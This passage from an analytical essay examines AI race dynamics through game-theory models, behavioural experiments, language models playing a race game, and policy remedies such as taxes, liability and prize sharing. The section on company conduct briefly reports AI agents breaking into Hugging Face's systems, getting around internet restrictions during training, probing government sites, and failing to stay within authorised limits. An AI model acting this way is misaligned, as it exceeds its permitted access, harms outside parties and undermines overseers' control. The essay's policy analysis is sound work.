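A catastrophe in this example destroys only the prize, so the price of anarchy is a usable number. Compared with stopping at once, the price of anarchy (the worst equilibrium) is about 3.3 and the price of stability (the best equilibrium) is about 1.65. Agreeing on who drops out first would halve the price of anarchy but not remove the gap.

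### When news arrives late

Outsiders can't be sure immediately that a firm has stopped advancing, so Fudenberg and Koh assume that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses business to a rival that is still advancing, and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, no firm gains by stopping first. Racing forever is then an equilibrium, in which catastrophe is certain.

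How long is long enough depends on the numbers. In one of the paper's illustrations, a firm's own progress raises its profits by 50 percent a year and its rival's progress lowers them by 25 percent. The hazard is 1 a year, which means a 63 percent chance of catastrophe in any year, and the discount rate is 10 percent. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if

news per year < (discount rate × gain from own progress) ÷ (hazard − gain from own progress + loss from rival's progress)

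The right side is 0.1 × 0.5 ÷ 0.75, or one fifteenth, so news would have to take more than 15 years on average to arrive. If the firms discounted the future at 100 percent a year, an average delay of more than 18 months would be enough. Slow news alone is therefore unlikely to lead patient firms to certain ruin.

Shorter delays still make the firms stop late, because each prefers to stop only after confirming that its rival has. The paper proves that this overrun shrinks in proportion to the delay, but its upper bound is loose. In the illustration, where the firms would stop at once if they could see each other, the bound allows an average overrun of up to five months when news takes a week on average. At a hazard of 1 a year, that is a risk of catastrophe of up to about 35 percent.

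### When a rival may never stop

Distrust between rivals does more damage than delayed news. In another version of the model, each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. The table shows the outcomes in the same illustration when news takes two years on average to arrive.

| Chance that the rival would ever stop | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium |
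| 9% to 17% | Stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria |
| Above 17% | Two firms that are willing to stop rarely race forever |

If each firm gives its rival a 50 percent chance of being willing to stop, the probability that two willing firms race forever is at most 4 percent. These trust levels look easy to reach, but the illustration assumes an extreme hazard, so a firm gains a great deal from even a small chance of ending the race.

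Faster news can also do harm. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that the other is willing to stop. If news takes three years, two willing firms can both stop at an agreed date. If it takes one year, they can't, because each loses so little by waiting that it would do better to keep going until it saw that the other had stopped. Once news takes less than about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, since a willing rival would follow quickly. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore be worse than none, but only when trust is very low.

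All these results assume that the danger ends when development does. Fudenberg and Koh note that if the technology already built stayed dangerous, a high but steady hazard would not stop the race. Firms would face it whether or not they stopped, and they would have less future profit to protect.

### Pausing and resuming

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* responds to Dario Amodei's September 2026 call to slow AI development so that safety research can catch up. It examines whether firms that care only about profit would slow down without government help. A firm can now choose any speed from zero to full speed at any time. The safety threshold described earlier represents progress in safety research and institutions, and it rises more slowly than a firm advances at full speed. Development at or below the threshold is safe, but pausing above it remains dangerous until safety catches up.

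The paper compares racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with a strategy called pacing:

- If the firms are level and below the threshold, both race up to it. Once there, both advance only as fast as safety does.
- If they are level and not far above the threshold, both pause until safety catches up. If they are too far above it, both race.
- If one firm is behind, it races until it catches up. The leader may go further ahead for a while, but it then pauses or slows down to let its rival draw level, unless racing forever would pay more.

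In another invented example, a year of full-speed development raises a firm's profits by 30 percent and lowers its rival's by 20 percent. Safety rises at half of full speed, the discount rate is 15 percent, and the hazard above the threshold is constant.

If both firms race instead of pacing, each makes an extra half-year of progress every year. Each gains 15 points of profit growth from its own extra progress and loses 10 from its rival's, a net gain of 5 points. So together they prefer racing if the hazard is below 5 percent a year and pacing if it is above.

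The other limit concerns a leader that slows down alone. It gives up 15 points of profit growth because its rival keeps racing. But if the rival is still behind the safety threshold, the leader's restraint removes the danger for a while. When the hazard is above 15 percent a year, that temporary safety is worth the lost growth, so racing forever is no longer an equilibrium.

| Hazard above the threshold | Racing is an equilibrium | Pacing is an equilibrium | The two firms prefer |
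|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Yes | No | Racing |
| 5% to 15% a year | Yes | Yes | Pacing |
| Above 15% a year | No | Yes | Pacing |

Fudenberg and Koh prove this pattern in general for strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions. The limits are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety progress, α the gain from a firm's own progress and β the loss from its rival's. Faster safety progress lowers both limits. If safety rose at 80 percent of full speed, the limits would be 2 and 6 percent.

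In the middle row, the same two firms facing the same danger can either avoid all risk or race until a catastrophe is certain. At a hazard of 10 percent a year, pacing is worth 10 times a firm's current yearly profit, and racing is worth 6.7 times. Both firms know that pacing is better, but a firm that expects its rival to race does best to race too.

In the first row, the firms have no coordination problem. They would choose racing over pacing even in an enforceable agreement, because they count only their own profits. The remaining gap is between the firms' joint optimum and the social optimum, and watching each other does not reduce it.

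### Answering with a threat

Firms might do better if they could also react to a rival's past behavior. For example, a firm could pace as long as its rival does, and race forever if the rival ever stops pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat can sustain pacing when both firms prefer pacing to racing and the hazard stays below the upper limit, which makes the threat credible. In the example, these conditions hold across the whole middle row.

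They also prove that perpetual racing is the only possible outcome, even when firms can use such threats, if the hazard is below the lower limit and firms are impatient enough. The second condition is demanding, since in the example the discount rate and the hazard would have to add up to more than 130 percent a year. If they don't, the proof doesn't settle whether the firms could restrain themselves at least part of the time.

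The equilibrium the firms prefer is not always the safest. Fudenberg and Koh find that, under some conditions, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development and both do better than if they always paced. The example meets these conditions at a hazard of 10 percent. Taking turns would leave outsiders, whose losses the firms ignore, worse off.

Pacing also has to start in time. In the example with a 10 percent hazard, suppose the firms are level and already above the safety threshold. If safety would take more than about 3.2 years to catch up, waiting is worth less to them than racing forever, so they race even under the pacing strategy.

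Another obstacle is that firms can hide their progress. In the last part of the paper, neither rivals nor the market see a firm's latest model until the firm deploys it after a fixed delay. A firm can use the delay to build a lead before its rival finds out and starts to race. In the middle row, pacing survives delays of up to 5.8 years at a hazard of 10 percent, but only up to about one year at 6 percent. Firms are more tempted to cheat when the danger is lower, because they have less to lose if the race resumes. Firms may therefore gain by revealing internal progress, for instance to outside evaluators.

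These results assume that the safety threshold advances on its own and that both firms can measure it exactly. Real laboratories disagree about how safe their systems are, so they could hardly tell whether a rival was keeping pace with the threshold or racing ahead of it.

### Does the size of the disaster drop out?

In both of these models, more danger makes restraint easier to sustain. Tan's claim that a larger disaster has no such effect rests on a comparison of two payoffs. A technology is worth V to whoever deploys it successfully, deploying it costs I, and it is safe with probability π. The other player gets a share S of its value. If it is unsafe, each player loses D. The two can expect

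- player that deploys: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- player that doesn't: SπV − (1 − π)D

Tan assumes that each player rushes to deploy as soon as the first payoff is larger than the second. The expected loss (1 − π)D is the same in both, so it cancels, and the players race to deploy once V reaches

I/((1 − 2S)π)

A planner who adds up both players' payoffs counts the loss twice and deploys only when V reaches

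(I + 2(1 − π)D)/π

The table below uses I = 10 and π = 0.9, and the second player gets nothing (S = 0). The middle column shows when a player who deploys can expect to break even.

| Loss to each player, D | Players race to deploy at V = | Deployer breaks even at V = | Planner deploys at V = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 122 | 233 |

The gap between the first and last columns grows with the size of the disaster. The suicide region mentioned earlier lies between the first and second columns, where players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

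The algebra is correct, but the loss cancels only if the rival will go ahead anyway. Tan also compares the two payoffs at the same moment and with the same π, so the rival's system is equally dangerous. But in Tan's model, π rises with the time spent on safety research, so the comparison leaves out the main benefit of waiting.

Suppose instead that the rival deploys now only with probability q. Otherwise both wait a year, π rises from 0.9 to 0.95, and each is equally likely to be the one that then deploys. For a prize of V = 50:

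| Loss to each player, D | The player holds back if |
|---|---|
| 100 | never |
| 1,000 | q is below 49% |
| 10,000 | q is below 93% |

The size of the disaster now matters a great deal. It stops mattering entirely only when q is 100 percent, meaning the rival is certain to deploy at once.

The loss also returns if the players' systems differ in safety. In Tan's formula for that case, with S = 0, the advantage of deploying first includes D times the difference between a player's own π and its rival's. A player who thinks its own system is safer becomes more eager to deploy as D grows, to keep the rival from deploying a worse one. Tan calls this the saviour premium. The formula also implies that a player who knows its system is less safe should be more reluctant as D grows. But if each player believes its own system is safer, a larger disaster makes both hurry.

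Tan's proof that players deploy earlier than the planner wants covers only prizes that go almost entirely to the winner, although Tan writes that they always do. In the first row of the earlier table, if the second player got more than a third of the prize, the race would start later than the planner wants. This is why Tan suggests sharing the prize, along with making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable.

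In another respect, the planner's figure is too low. It is the value of V above which deploying now is better than never deploying, but waiting can be better still. At V = 50 and D = 100, the two players would together expect 15 from deploying now and 27.5 from deploying a year later with a safer system, so a planner would wait even though V is well above 33.

### Restraint before the race begins

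In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a different conclusion from Tan about the size of the danger. In their model, two countries each choose whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate and put less effort into reducing risk. One country is certain to develop AGI first, and it gets a payoff of A while the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either country accelerates, both bear an expected loss c.

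With A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.2 and c = 30 (invented numbers), a country can expect the following.

| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps to the baseline | 60 | 6 |
| Country accelerates | 54 | 30 |

If the rival keeps to the baseline, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), or 24, but loses c, or 30, so it holds back and mutual restraint is an equilibrium. If c were only 10, each country would do better by accelerating whatever the rival did, and both would end up with 50 instead of 60.

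In the second column, the expected cost cancels out, as it does in Tan's model. Once the rival accelerates, the country bears that cost whatever it does, so it accelerates too for the gain of 24. A large danger makes restraint stable but leaves mutual racing as a second equilibrium. Mutual racing would no longer be an equilibrium if the second country to accelerate added more than 24 to the expected cost, but the model assumes it adds no danger.

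Tan replies that once a race is under way, the rival's acceleration is the default and not a choice that anyone can deter.

 

The reply has some force, since laboratories and governments are already racing. But countries in a race can still respond to each other, as a second version of the model by Abraham and colleagues shows. In that version, the countries choose their pace again in every round until AGI arrives. Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and the countries' returns until then do not depend on their pace. Each country keeps to the baseline until it sees the other accelerate, and then accelerates for good.

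A country that breaks away has better odds only if AGI arrives before its rival responds. If the response takes one round, the expected gain is a tenth of 24, or 2.4, and restraint holds whenever c is larger than that. A cost of 10 is therefore enough to prevent the race here, though it was too small when the countries chose only once.

The benefit shrinks if countries respond slowly. At a cost of 10, restraint holds if a country takes up to five rounds to notice that its rival has accelerated, but not if it takes six. Restraint would also be harder to sustain if acceleration paid off before AGI arrived, for instance through better commercial products. Abraham and colleagues conclude that even countries with a shared interest in restraint need a way to verify that the other is keeping to it.

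## Do people in such races behave as the models predict?

The models assume that contestants work out their own best choice and expect their rivals to do the same. Economists and psychologists have tested parts of this with paid volunteers. In some experiments, a group tries to avoid a shared disaster but has no prize to win. Others offer a prize but have no disaster. Two experiments from 2026 imitate an AI race with both a prize and a risk, but the risk falls only on the player who takes it. The experiments therefore test the hazard externality and the contest incentive separately.

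### A common disaster and no prize

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes a game in which six players each start with €40. In each of ten rounds, every player pays €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, they lose it all with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

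| Chance of losing everything | Each player keeps if all pay €20 | Each expects if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €20 | €36 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 |
| 90% | €20 | €4 |

At 90 percent, the players do best if they all pay €20. This is also an equilibrium, because a player who paid nothing would make the group miss the target and could expect to keep only €4. But nobody paying is an equilibrium too, because no player can raise €120 alone. The price of stability is therefore 1 and the price of anarchy is 5.

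Milinski and colleagues found that half of the groups facing a 90 percent risk reached the target and the others narrowly missed it. A near miss is a very bad result because the players pay almost the full cost and still face the danger. If members of the failed groups paid nearly €20 each, they kept about €2 on average, and players across all the groups at this level of risk averaged about €11, roughly midway between the two equilibria.

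Groups facing lower risks generally failed, though at 10 percent this was not a mistake, since players keep more by accepting the risk. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which reuses the game, stresses that only about half the groups succeeded even at the highest risk. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups did better when players could share their mood and expectations, although this did not change the behaviour of committed free riders.

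### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's players knew that €120 would keep them safe, but AI developers don't know how much precaution is enough. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how much this uncertainty matters with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 10 poker chips at €0.10 each and another 10 at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15.

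Some groups knew that 150 chips would be enough. If everyone else in such a group buys 15 chips, a student who buys fewer loses €15, so buying 15 each is an equilibrium. Other groups knew only that the number lay between 100 and 200, and a spinning wheel chose it after they had bought their chips. In that range, each extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The buyer gains €0.15 on average from the lower risk and is paid another €0.05, much less than the €1 that an expensive chip costs. The other nine members together gain €1.80. Until the group has 100 chips, even a cheap chip costs its buyer more than it returns, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to buy none.

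| | Known threshold | Unknown threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in equilibrium | 0 or 150 | 0 |
| Best number of chips for the group | 150 | 200 |
| Chips bought, on average | 151 | 77 |
| Groups certain to avoid the disaster | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

With an unknown threshold, each student would have ended up with €30 if the group had bought 200 chips and €16 if nobody had bought any. The payoff rules imply that they actually got about €19 at most. They were more careful than the equilibrium predicts, but they gained less than a quarter of what they could have gained by cooperating. In contrast, when students knew the threshold and were unsure only of the size of the loss, which would be between €10 and €20, all ten groups avoided the disaster.

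Before buying chips, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, though neither was binding. When they didn't know the threshold, they proposed a target of 166 chips on average, pledged about 158 as a group and bought 77. When they knew the threshold, 98 percent bought at least as many as they had pledged. Even so, two groups failed because one member in each bought far fewer than pledged.

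The race models resemble the groups with an unknown threshold. If disaster strikes once total speed passes a threshold that is equally likely to be anywhere in a range starting at zero, the risk rises in proportion to total speed, as in the running model's R = hX. Fudenberg and Koh make the same connection in *Racing to Ruin*, where the hazard works as if catastrophe struck at an unknown level of technology.

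Knowing roughly where the danger starts may not be enough to restore cooperation. With the 2012 payoffs, buying the last expensive chip is in a student's own interest only if the possible thresholds span fewer than about 16 chips, because €15 divided by the width of the range must exceed €0.95. In the experiment, they spanned 100 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, by Barrett and Dannenberg, tested this kind of dividing line and found that behaviour changed sharply around it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that, in later experiments, an unknown threshold still led to more cooperation than no threshold at all.

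### Leaving something for later groups

In those games, the people who hold back also benefit from doing so. Hauser, Rand, Peysakhovich and Nowak (2014) removed that benefit in *Cooperating with the Future*. Groups of five took turns drawing from a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. If a group took no more than half, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, later groups got nothing. Since a group gained nothing from the refill, selfish members would each take 20.

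Most players took no more than their sustainable share, yet the pool almost always ran out because a minority took much more. If three members take 10 each and two take 20, the total is 70 and the next group gets nothing. The pool lasted when the members voted and everyone received the median amount, which would be 10 in this example, but only if the vote bound everyone.

These players gave up money for strangers who could not repay them, as contestants in a race might for the public or future generations. Their restraint achieved little because a few people could undo it. In a race where only the fastest contestant creates danger, a single contestant can likewise undo the restraint of the others.

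### A prize and no disaster

Laboratory contests show the opposite error. In *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, the economist Roman Sheremeta (2013) reviewed 30 studies of Tullock contests. People spent more than the equilibrium amount in nearly all of them, and the median excess was 72 percent. At that rate, the three firms competing for a prize of 90 would together spend about 103 instead of 60, more than the prize is worth. Contestants who cared only about money would not do this on average.

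Sheremeta discusses several explanations, including mistakes and the pleasure of winning. In one of his experiments, around 40 percent of participants paid to compete for a prize worth nothing. In the running model, if the pleasure of winning made the prize feel twice as large, the equilibrium risk would rise from 11 to 19 percent.

So the equilibrium may overstate how carelessly people treat a shared danger and understate how hard they compete. These errors bias the predicted gap in opposite directions, and we can't tell from measuring them separately which would be larger in a race with both. Students playing for small sums may also behave differently from managers with billions at stake.

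### An AI race with a private setback

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, combined a prize with a risk. They paired people online to play companies in a technology race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player further ahead won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them.

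Players also earned between 0.6 and 2.4 points each round, and always earned more by choosing Unsafe. At the end of the race, a winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance, depending on the pair, of losing all earnings from the race. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that risk, and the loser faced none.

If both players always choose Safe, each expects 59 points over an average race. If both always choose Unsafe, each expects 68 points multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback, so Safe is better for the pair once the maximum risk exceeds about 13 percent. The table compares the choices of the 338 people in the main analysis with the equilibrium among four simple strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and starting with either Safe or Unsafe and then copying the other player's last choice.

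| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices in equilibrium | Unsafe choices made | Points each in equilibrium | Points each if both always choose Safe | Points each from actual choices (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 64% | 61 | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 100% | 56% | 27 | 59 | 42 |
| 90% | 0% | 56% | 59 | 59 | 31 |

The last column is an estimate for a nine-round race, assuming that winners chose Unsafe somewhat more often than losers. At a maximum risk of 60 percent, players were more careful and earned more than the equilibrium predicts. At 90 percent, two self-interested players should have been able to keep each other safe, but they chose Unsafe more than half the time and lost nearly half of what they could have earned.

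Fernández Domingos and Han originally planned to compare only the 60 and 90 percent groups, and they found no difference. They added the 10 percent group later, and its higher rate of Unsafe choices is statistically significant. Players more willing to gamble in a separate task were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

In the researchers' main analysis, a player who had just chosen Safe had about 80 percent higher odds of choosing Unsafe if the opponent had just done so. In the statistical model they had planned in advance, this effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual standard for significance. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead went with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe, but this was significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. The effect disappeared for players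 who had just chosen Unsafe. The researchers caution that none of these patterns proves cause and effect.

The larger problem with applying the results to AI is that only a player who takes risks and wins or ties can suffer the setback. **The experiment therefore does not test a shared catastrophe**, as Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge. At a 90 percent risk, a player who stays half a step behind an Unsafe rival keeps all their earnings, while the rival will probably lose everything. The equilibrium switches to Safe because falling behind offers this protection, which it would not if the catastrophe were shared.

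Making the loser suffer the setback too would not be enough to fix this, because a player who always chooses Safe against an Unsafe rival earns only about 5 points and so has little to lose. A better test would put money that both players already had at risk, as Milinski and colleagues did with the €40. It would also vary the prize and the number of rivals, which were the same for every pair here.

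### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI language models play the same game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and 73 to 83 percent for three of Google's Gemini models.

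Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its overall Unsafe rate of 33 percent suggests that it mostly chose Safe at the middle risk. This pattern is the better one for the pair at each risk level, and at the middle risk it gives a better result than the equilibrium. But a model playing against a copy of itself has an easier task than two strangers, because both sides tend to make the same choice.

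The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, not one of the seven compared here, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent. When the researchers gave it the arithmetic for each round, its Unsafe rate rose from 52 to 61 percent.

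The wording of the prompts had an even larger effect. Describing a company's executive as risk-seeking instead of cautious raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The results are therefore better evidence about the models and their instructions than about how companies or people would behave.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. As players were added, GPT-5-nano's Unsafe rate went from 16 to 27 to 22 percent and GPT-5.4-nano's from 84 to 87 to 84 percent. The running model would predict a steady rise, which neither showed. But adding players also changed the payoff for each round, so this is a poor test of the prediction. The setback was still private in all these games.

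### What AI companies have said and done

The statements by Hassabis and Amodei in January 2026 fit the models of firms that would stop only if their rivals stopped too. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace and for countries to cooperate. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (ANI, 2026) reports that, of these proposals, Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this.

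Neither company promised to go slower on its own. Barrett and Dannenberg's students also proposed far more restraint than they delivered when the students did not know where the danger began, so proposals are weak evidence of what companies will do. Letting evaluators in does require a company to give something up, and it could help, because pacing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lasts only if firms cannot hide their new models for too long.

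Anthropic has also made its restraint depend more on its rivals. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reports that the company dropped this pledge in February and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors.

OpenAI's conduct is harder to reconcile with the simplest models. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) until 28 August, as it explains in *Path to Astra* (2026).

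In September, OpenAI paused more work on its most capable models. The Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, attributes this to an agent that got around internet restrictions during training. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, links it to incidents over the summer. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, says OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

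No binding rule forced OpenAI to do any of this, and the White House Accord it signed on 29 September is voluntary. In the running model, a contestant that halves its speed alone ends up worse off, so the model predicts that OpenAI would have kept going. But that model assumes contestants already know how dangerous speed is and that their own losses never change.

### Why a pause does not measure the gap

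A company that learns its work is more dangerous than it thought may slow down without bringing the risk any closer to the social optimum. Suppose accidents show every contestant in the running model that each unit of speed adds twice as much risk as they had believed. In the new equilibrium, their total speed falls from 110 to 55. This would look like great restraint to an observer, but the risk would still be 11 percent. The planner would also halve the speed, from 3 to 1.5, so the rivals would still take about 37 times as much risk as the planner would.

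A company may also pause to protect itself. If its agents break into another firm's systems, it can face lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, and an AI that ignores its limits is a bad product. Like the setbacks in the AI-race experiment, these losses are private, so they give a company reason to be careful even if it disregards harm to others. A company that responded only to such losses would fix the faults that hurt it but might still take large risks with the public.

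The pauses were short compared with the delays that would matter in Gan's model. If one of the three laboratories in his baseline delayed its whole programme by two weeks and continued its safety research, the cumulative hazard would fall by about 0.014, or 1 percent of the difference between racing and the common rule. OpenAI's two-week pause in August covered only part of its training.

Holding back a release does not necessarily stop development either. On 6 October, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics papers produced by an AI it had not released (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). Rivals did not visibly stop development either. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, though it had presumably been developing the model since well before OpenAI's pause.

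Fast development would not prove that the gap is large, either. If outsiders gained enough from speed, the planner in the running model would choose the same 11 percent risk as the rivals. To measure the gap, we need to know how likely a catastrophe is at the companies' present speed, how that changes when they slow down, and what the public gains and loses. Companies could help with the first two by publishing estimates of catastrophic risk before and after each pause. We would also learn more about a company's willingness to make sacrifices for others if it paused when the danger fell mainly on outsiders and kept to the pause while rivals caught up.

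## What tax, liability or rule would close the gap?

The AI companies' pauses in 2026 did not change what a company gains by going faster. A lasting remedy has to address at least one of the gap's two causes, by reducing the reward for speed or by making contestants bear the harm that now falls on others. The table shows the risk that rivals would take under each remedy in the running model's baseline.

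| | Speed improves the odds of winning | Speed does not affect who wins |
|---|---|---|
| Each contestant bears only its own loss | 11% | 3% |
| Each contestant pays for all the harm its own speed risks | 1.1% | 0.3% |

Reaching the social optimum of 0.3 percent requires both remedies. But small departures from the optimum reduce welfare only slightly, so either remedy alone recovers most of the loss. Ending the contest recovers 79 percent of it, and making contestants pay for the harm recovers 96 percent.

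Making the contestants pay for the harm works better here than ending the contest, because most of the harm falls on outsiders. If a catastrophe hurt only the contestants, ending the contest would work slightly better.

### The size of the tax

Suppose a government charges each contestant an amount t per unit of risk that its own speed adds. An extra unit of speed then costs the contestant h(L + t) instead of hL, and the steps that gave the equilibrium risk now give

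(n − 1)v/n + B = R(L + t)

The left side is 11 in the baseline, so for R to be 0.3 percent, L + t has to be 11/0.003, or about 3,667. Since L is 100, the tax is about 3,567 per unit of risk, or about 36 per percentage point.

Rivals and outsiders would together lose 900 in a catastrophe, so each percentage point of risk does them expected harm of only 9. Economists often recommend a Pigouvian tax, which equals the harm done to others. Here, a tax of 9 per percentage point would leave the risk at 1.1 percent. The remaining 27 of the required tax offsets the contest incentive.

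At the optimum, each contestant adds 0.1 points of risk and pays a tax of about 3.6. It also loses 3.6 of private value by going slower, but its expected loss from catastrophe falls by 10.7. It therefore ends up about 3.5 better off than in the untaxed race, even if the government keeps the money. Contestants who would oppose paying the tax alone could therefore want it for everyone.

The government has to know the size of the prize to set this tax. If the prize were 24 instead of 12, a tax of 36 would leave a risk of about 0.5 percent, and the right tax would be 62. A speed limit avoids this difficulty, because limiting every contestant to a speed of 1 makes the risk 0.3 percent whatever the prize.

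But the limit needs a penalty to enforce it. A contestant that broke it while the other two obeyed would do best to run at about 20 times the legal speed, and would gain about 8. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, the fine would have to be more than about 16 to deter cheating, which is more than the prize.

Both remedies require a government that can observe speed and knows how much danger it adds. Research computing power is probably the easiest stand-in for speed, and the common rule in Gan's model controls it.

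### Liability when nobody can collect

Liability could work like a Pigouvian tax that a contestant pays only after the harm occurs. If each contestant expected to pay 900 whenever its own speed caused a catastrophe, the risk would again be 1.1 percent. After an extinction, however, there would be no court and no one to compensate.

Even if people survived, a company could not pay more than it owns. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) explains why companies that could not pay for the harm they might do take too little care. If each contestant in the baseline has assets of 12, the same as the prize, liability reduces the risk only from 11 to 9.8 percent.

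The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that a company pays for the uncollectable risk while the company still exists. The rarer such accidents are, the larger the damages must be. If they were 10 times as common as catastrophes, a contestant in the baseline would have to pay 90 for each one to cover the 900. To keep the damages down to 12, accidents would have to be 75 times as common as catastrophes.

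Tan instead wants developers to put up money before they deploy. They could place it with an independent custodian or in a catastrophe bond, a fund whose investors lose their money if a defined event occurs. A developer that deployed without an independent safety certificate would forfeit the money, whether or not a disaster followed.

In Tan's two-player model, a liability of twice each player's own loss makes players wait until the planner would deploy. In the earlier example, with a loss of 100 each and a 90 percent chance that the system is safe, a liability of 200 raises the value at which players deploy from 11 to 33. This does not close the suicide region as originally defined, although Tan says it does. At a value of 33, a player who deploys still expects to lose 10, because it bears both its own loss and the liability. It deploys anyway because it expects to lose just as much if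 its rival goes first.

Tan admits that nobody could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin. But the deposit could be much smaller, because under the proposal a developer would lose it for any uncertified deployment, whereas the formula assumes a liability that applies only if the system proves unsafe. In the example, where that happens a tenth of the time, certain loss of a deposit of 20 would deter as much as a liability of 200.

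Companies could not afford even this smaller deposit for the worst risks. The earlier estimate put the expected loss from a 1 percent chance of killing every American at $34 trillion, so a company worth $1 trillion could cover the expected loss only if the chance were below about 0.03 percent.

For this reason Tan expects liability to work best for severe accidents that people survive. It could still reduce extinction risk if the same faults cause both kinds of disaster, since a developer cannot know in advance how bad an accident will be. However, a developer might willingly forfeit the deposit if it expected to win total dominance.

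### Sharing the prize

Prize sharing instead reduces the incentive to win. In the running model, agreeing to split half the prize equally, whoever won, would cut the risk from 11 to 7 percent. Splitting all of it would still leave a 3 percent risk, because each contestant would ignore the harm to others. Sharing also reduces how strong the other remedies need to be. With half the prize shared, the tax that reaches the optimum falls from 36 to 22 for each point of risk.

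Tan calculates how large the loser's share S has to be for players to wait as long as the planner would:

S = (1 − π)D/[I + 2(1 − π)D]

Here π is the chance that the system is safe, D is each player's loss and I is the cost of deploying. With the same figures, the share is one third. If the loss is 1,000 instead of 100, the share is about 48 percent, and a small error in it greatly changes when players deploy. At 40 percent, they would deploy at a value of 56, while the planner would wait until 233. At 50 percent, they would never deploy, because the one that did would pay the cost and get no more than its rival. Tan prefers to set the share too high rather than too low because delay does limited harm.

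A different version is the windfall clause that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, under which companies would promise in advance to give a large part of any extremely large AI profits to good causes. Bova and colleagues add such a promise to the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In their version, the pledge τ is the fraction of the prize that the winner gives away. Donation enmity d measures how much a firm dislikes seeing the money go to the chosen causes, from 0 if the firm likes this as much as winning the money itself to 1 if it finds this as bad as a disaster.

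The clause multiplies the enmity between firms by

(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

With a full pledge this is zero, so no firm has a reason to skimp on safety. The table applies their formulas to two firms with an enmity of 0.5, a maximum capability μ of 2 and a donation enmity of 0.3. Winning safely without a pledge is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0.

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff |
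|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0.58 |
| Half | 14% | 0.62 |
| All | 0% | 0.70 |

The firms are better off even after giving away the whole prize, because they never lose it in a disaster. Bova and colleagues find that firms gain from a full pledge as long as their donation enmity, or how much they dislike the causes that receive the prize, is below a limit. The limit is about 0.42 in this example and higher in more dangerous races. With three firms, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1, it is about 0.92, so those firms would sign the pledge even if they thought the causes nearly as bad as a disaster.

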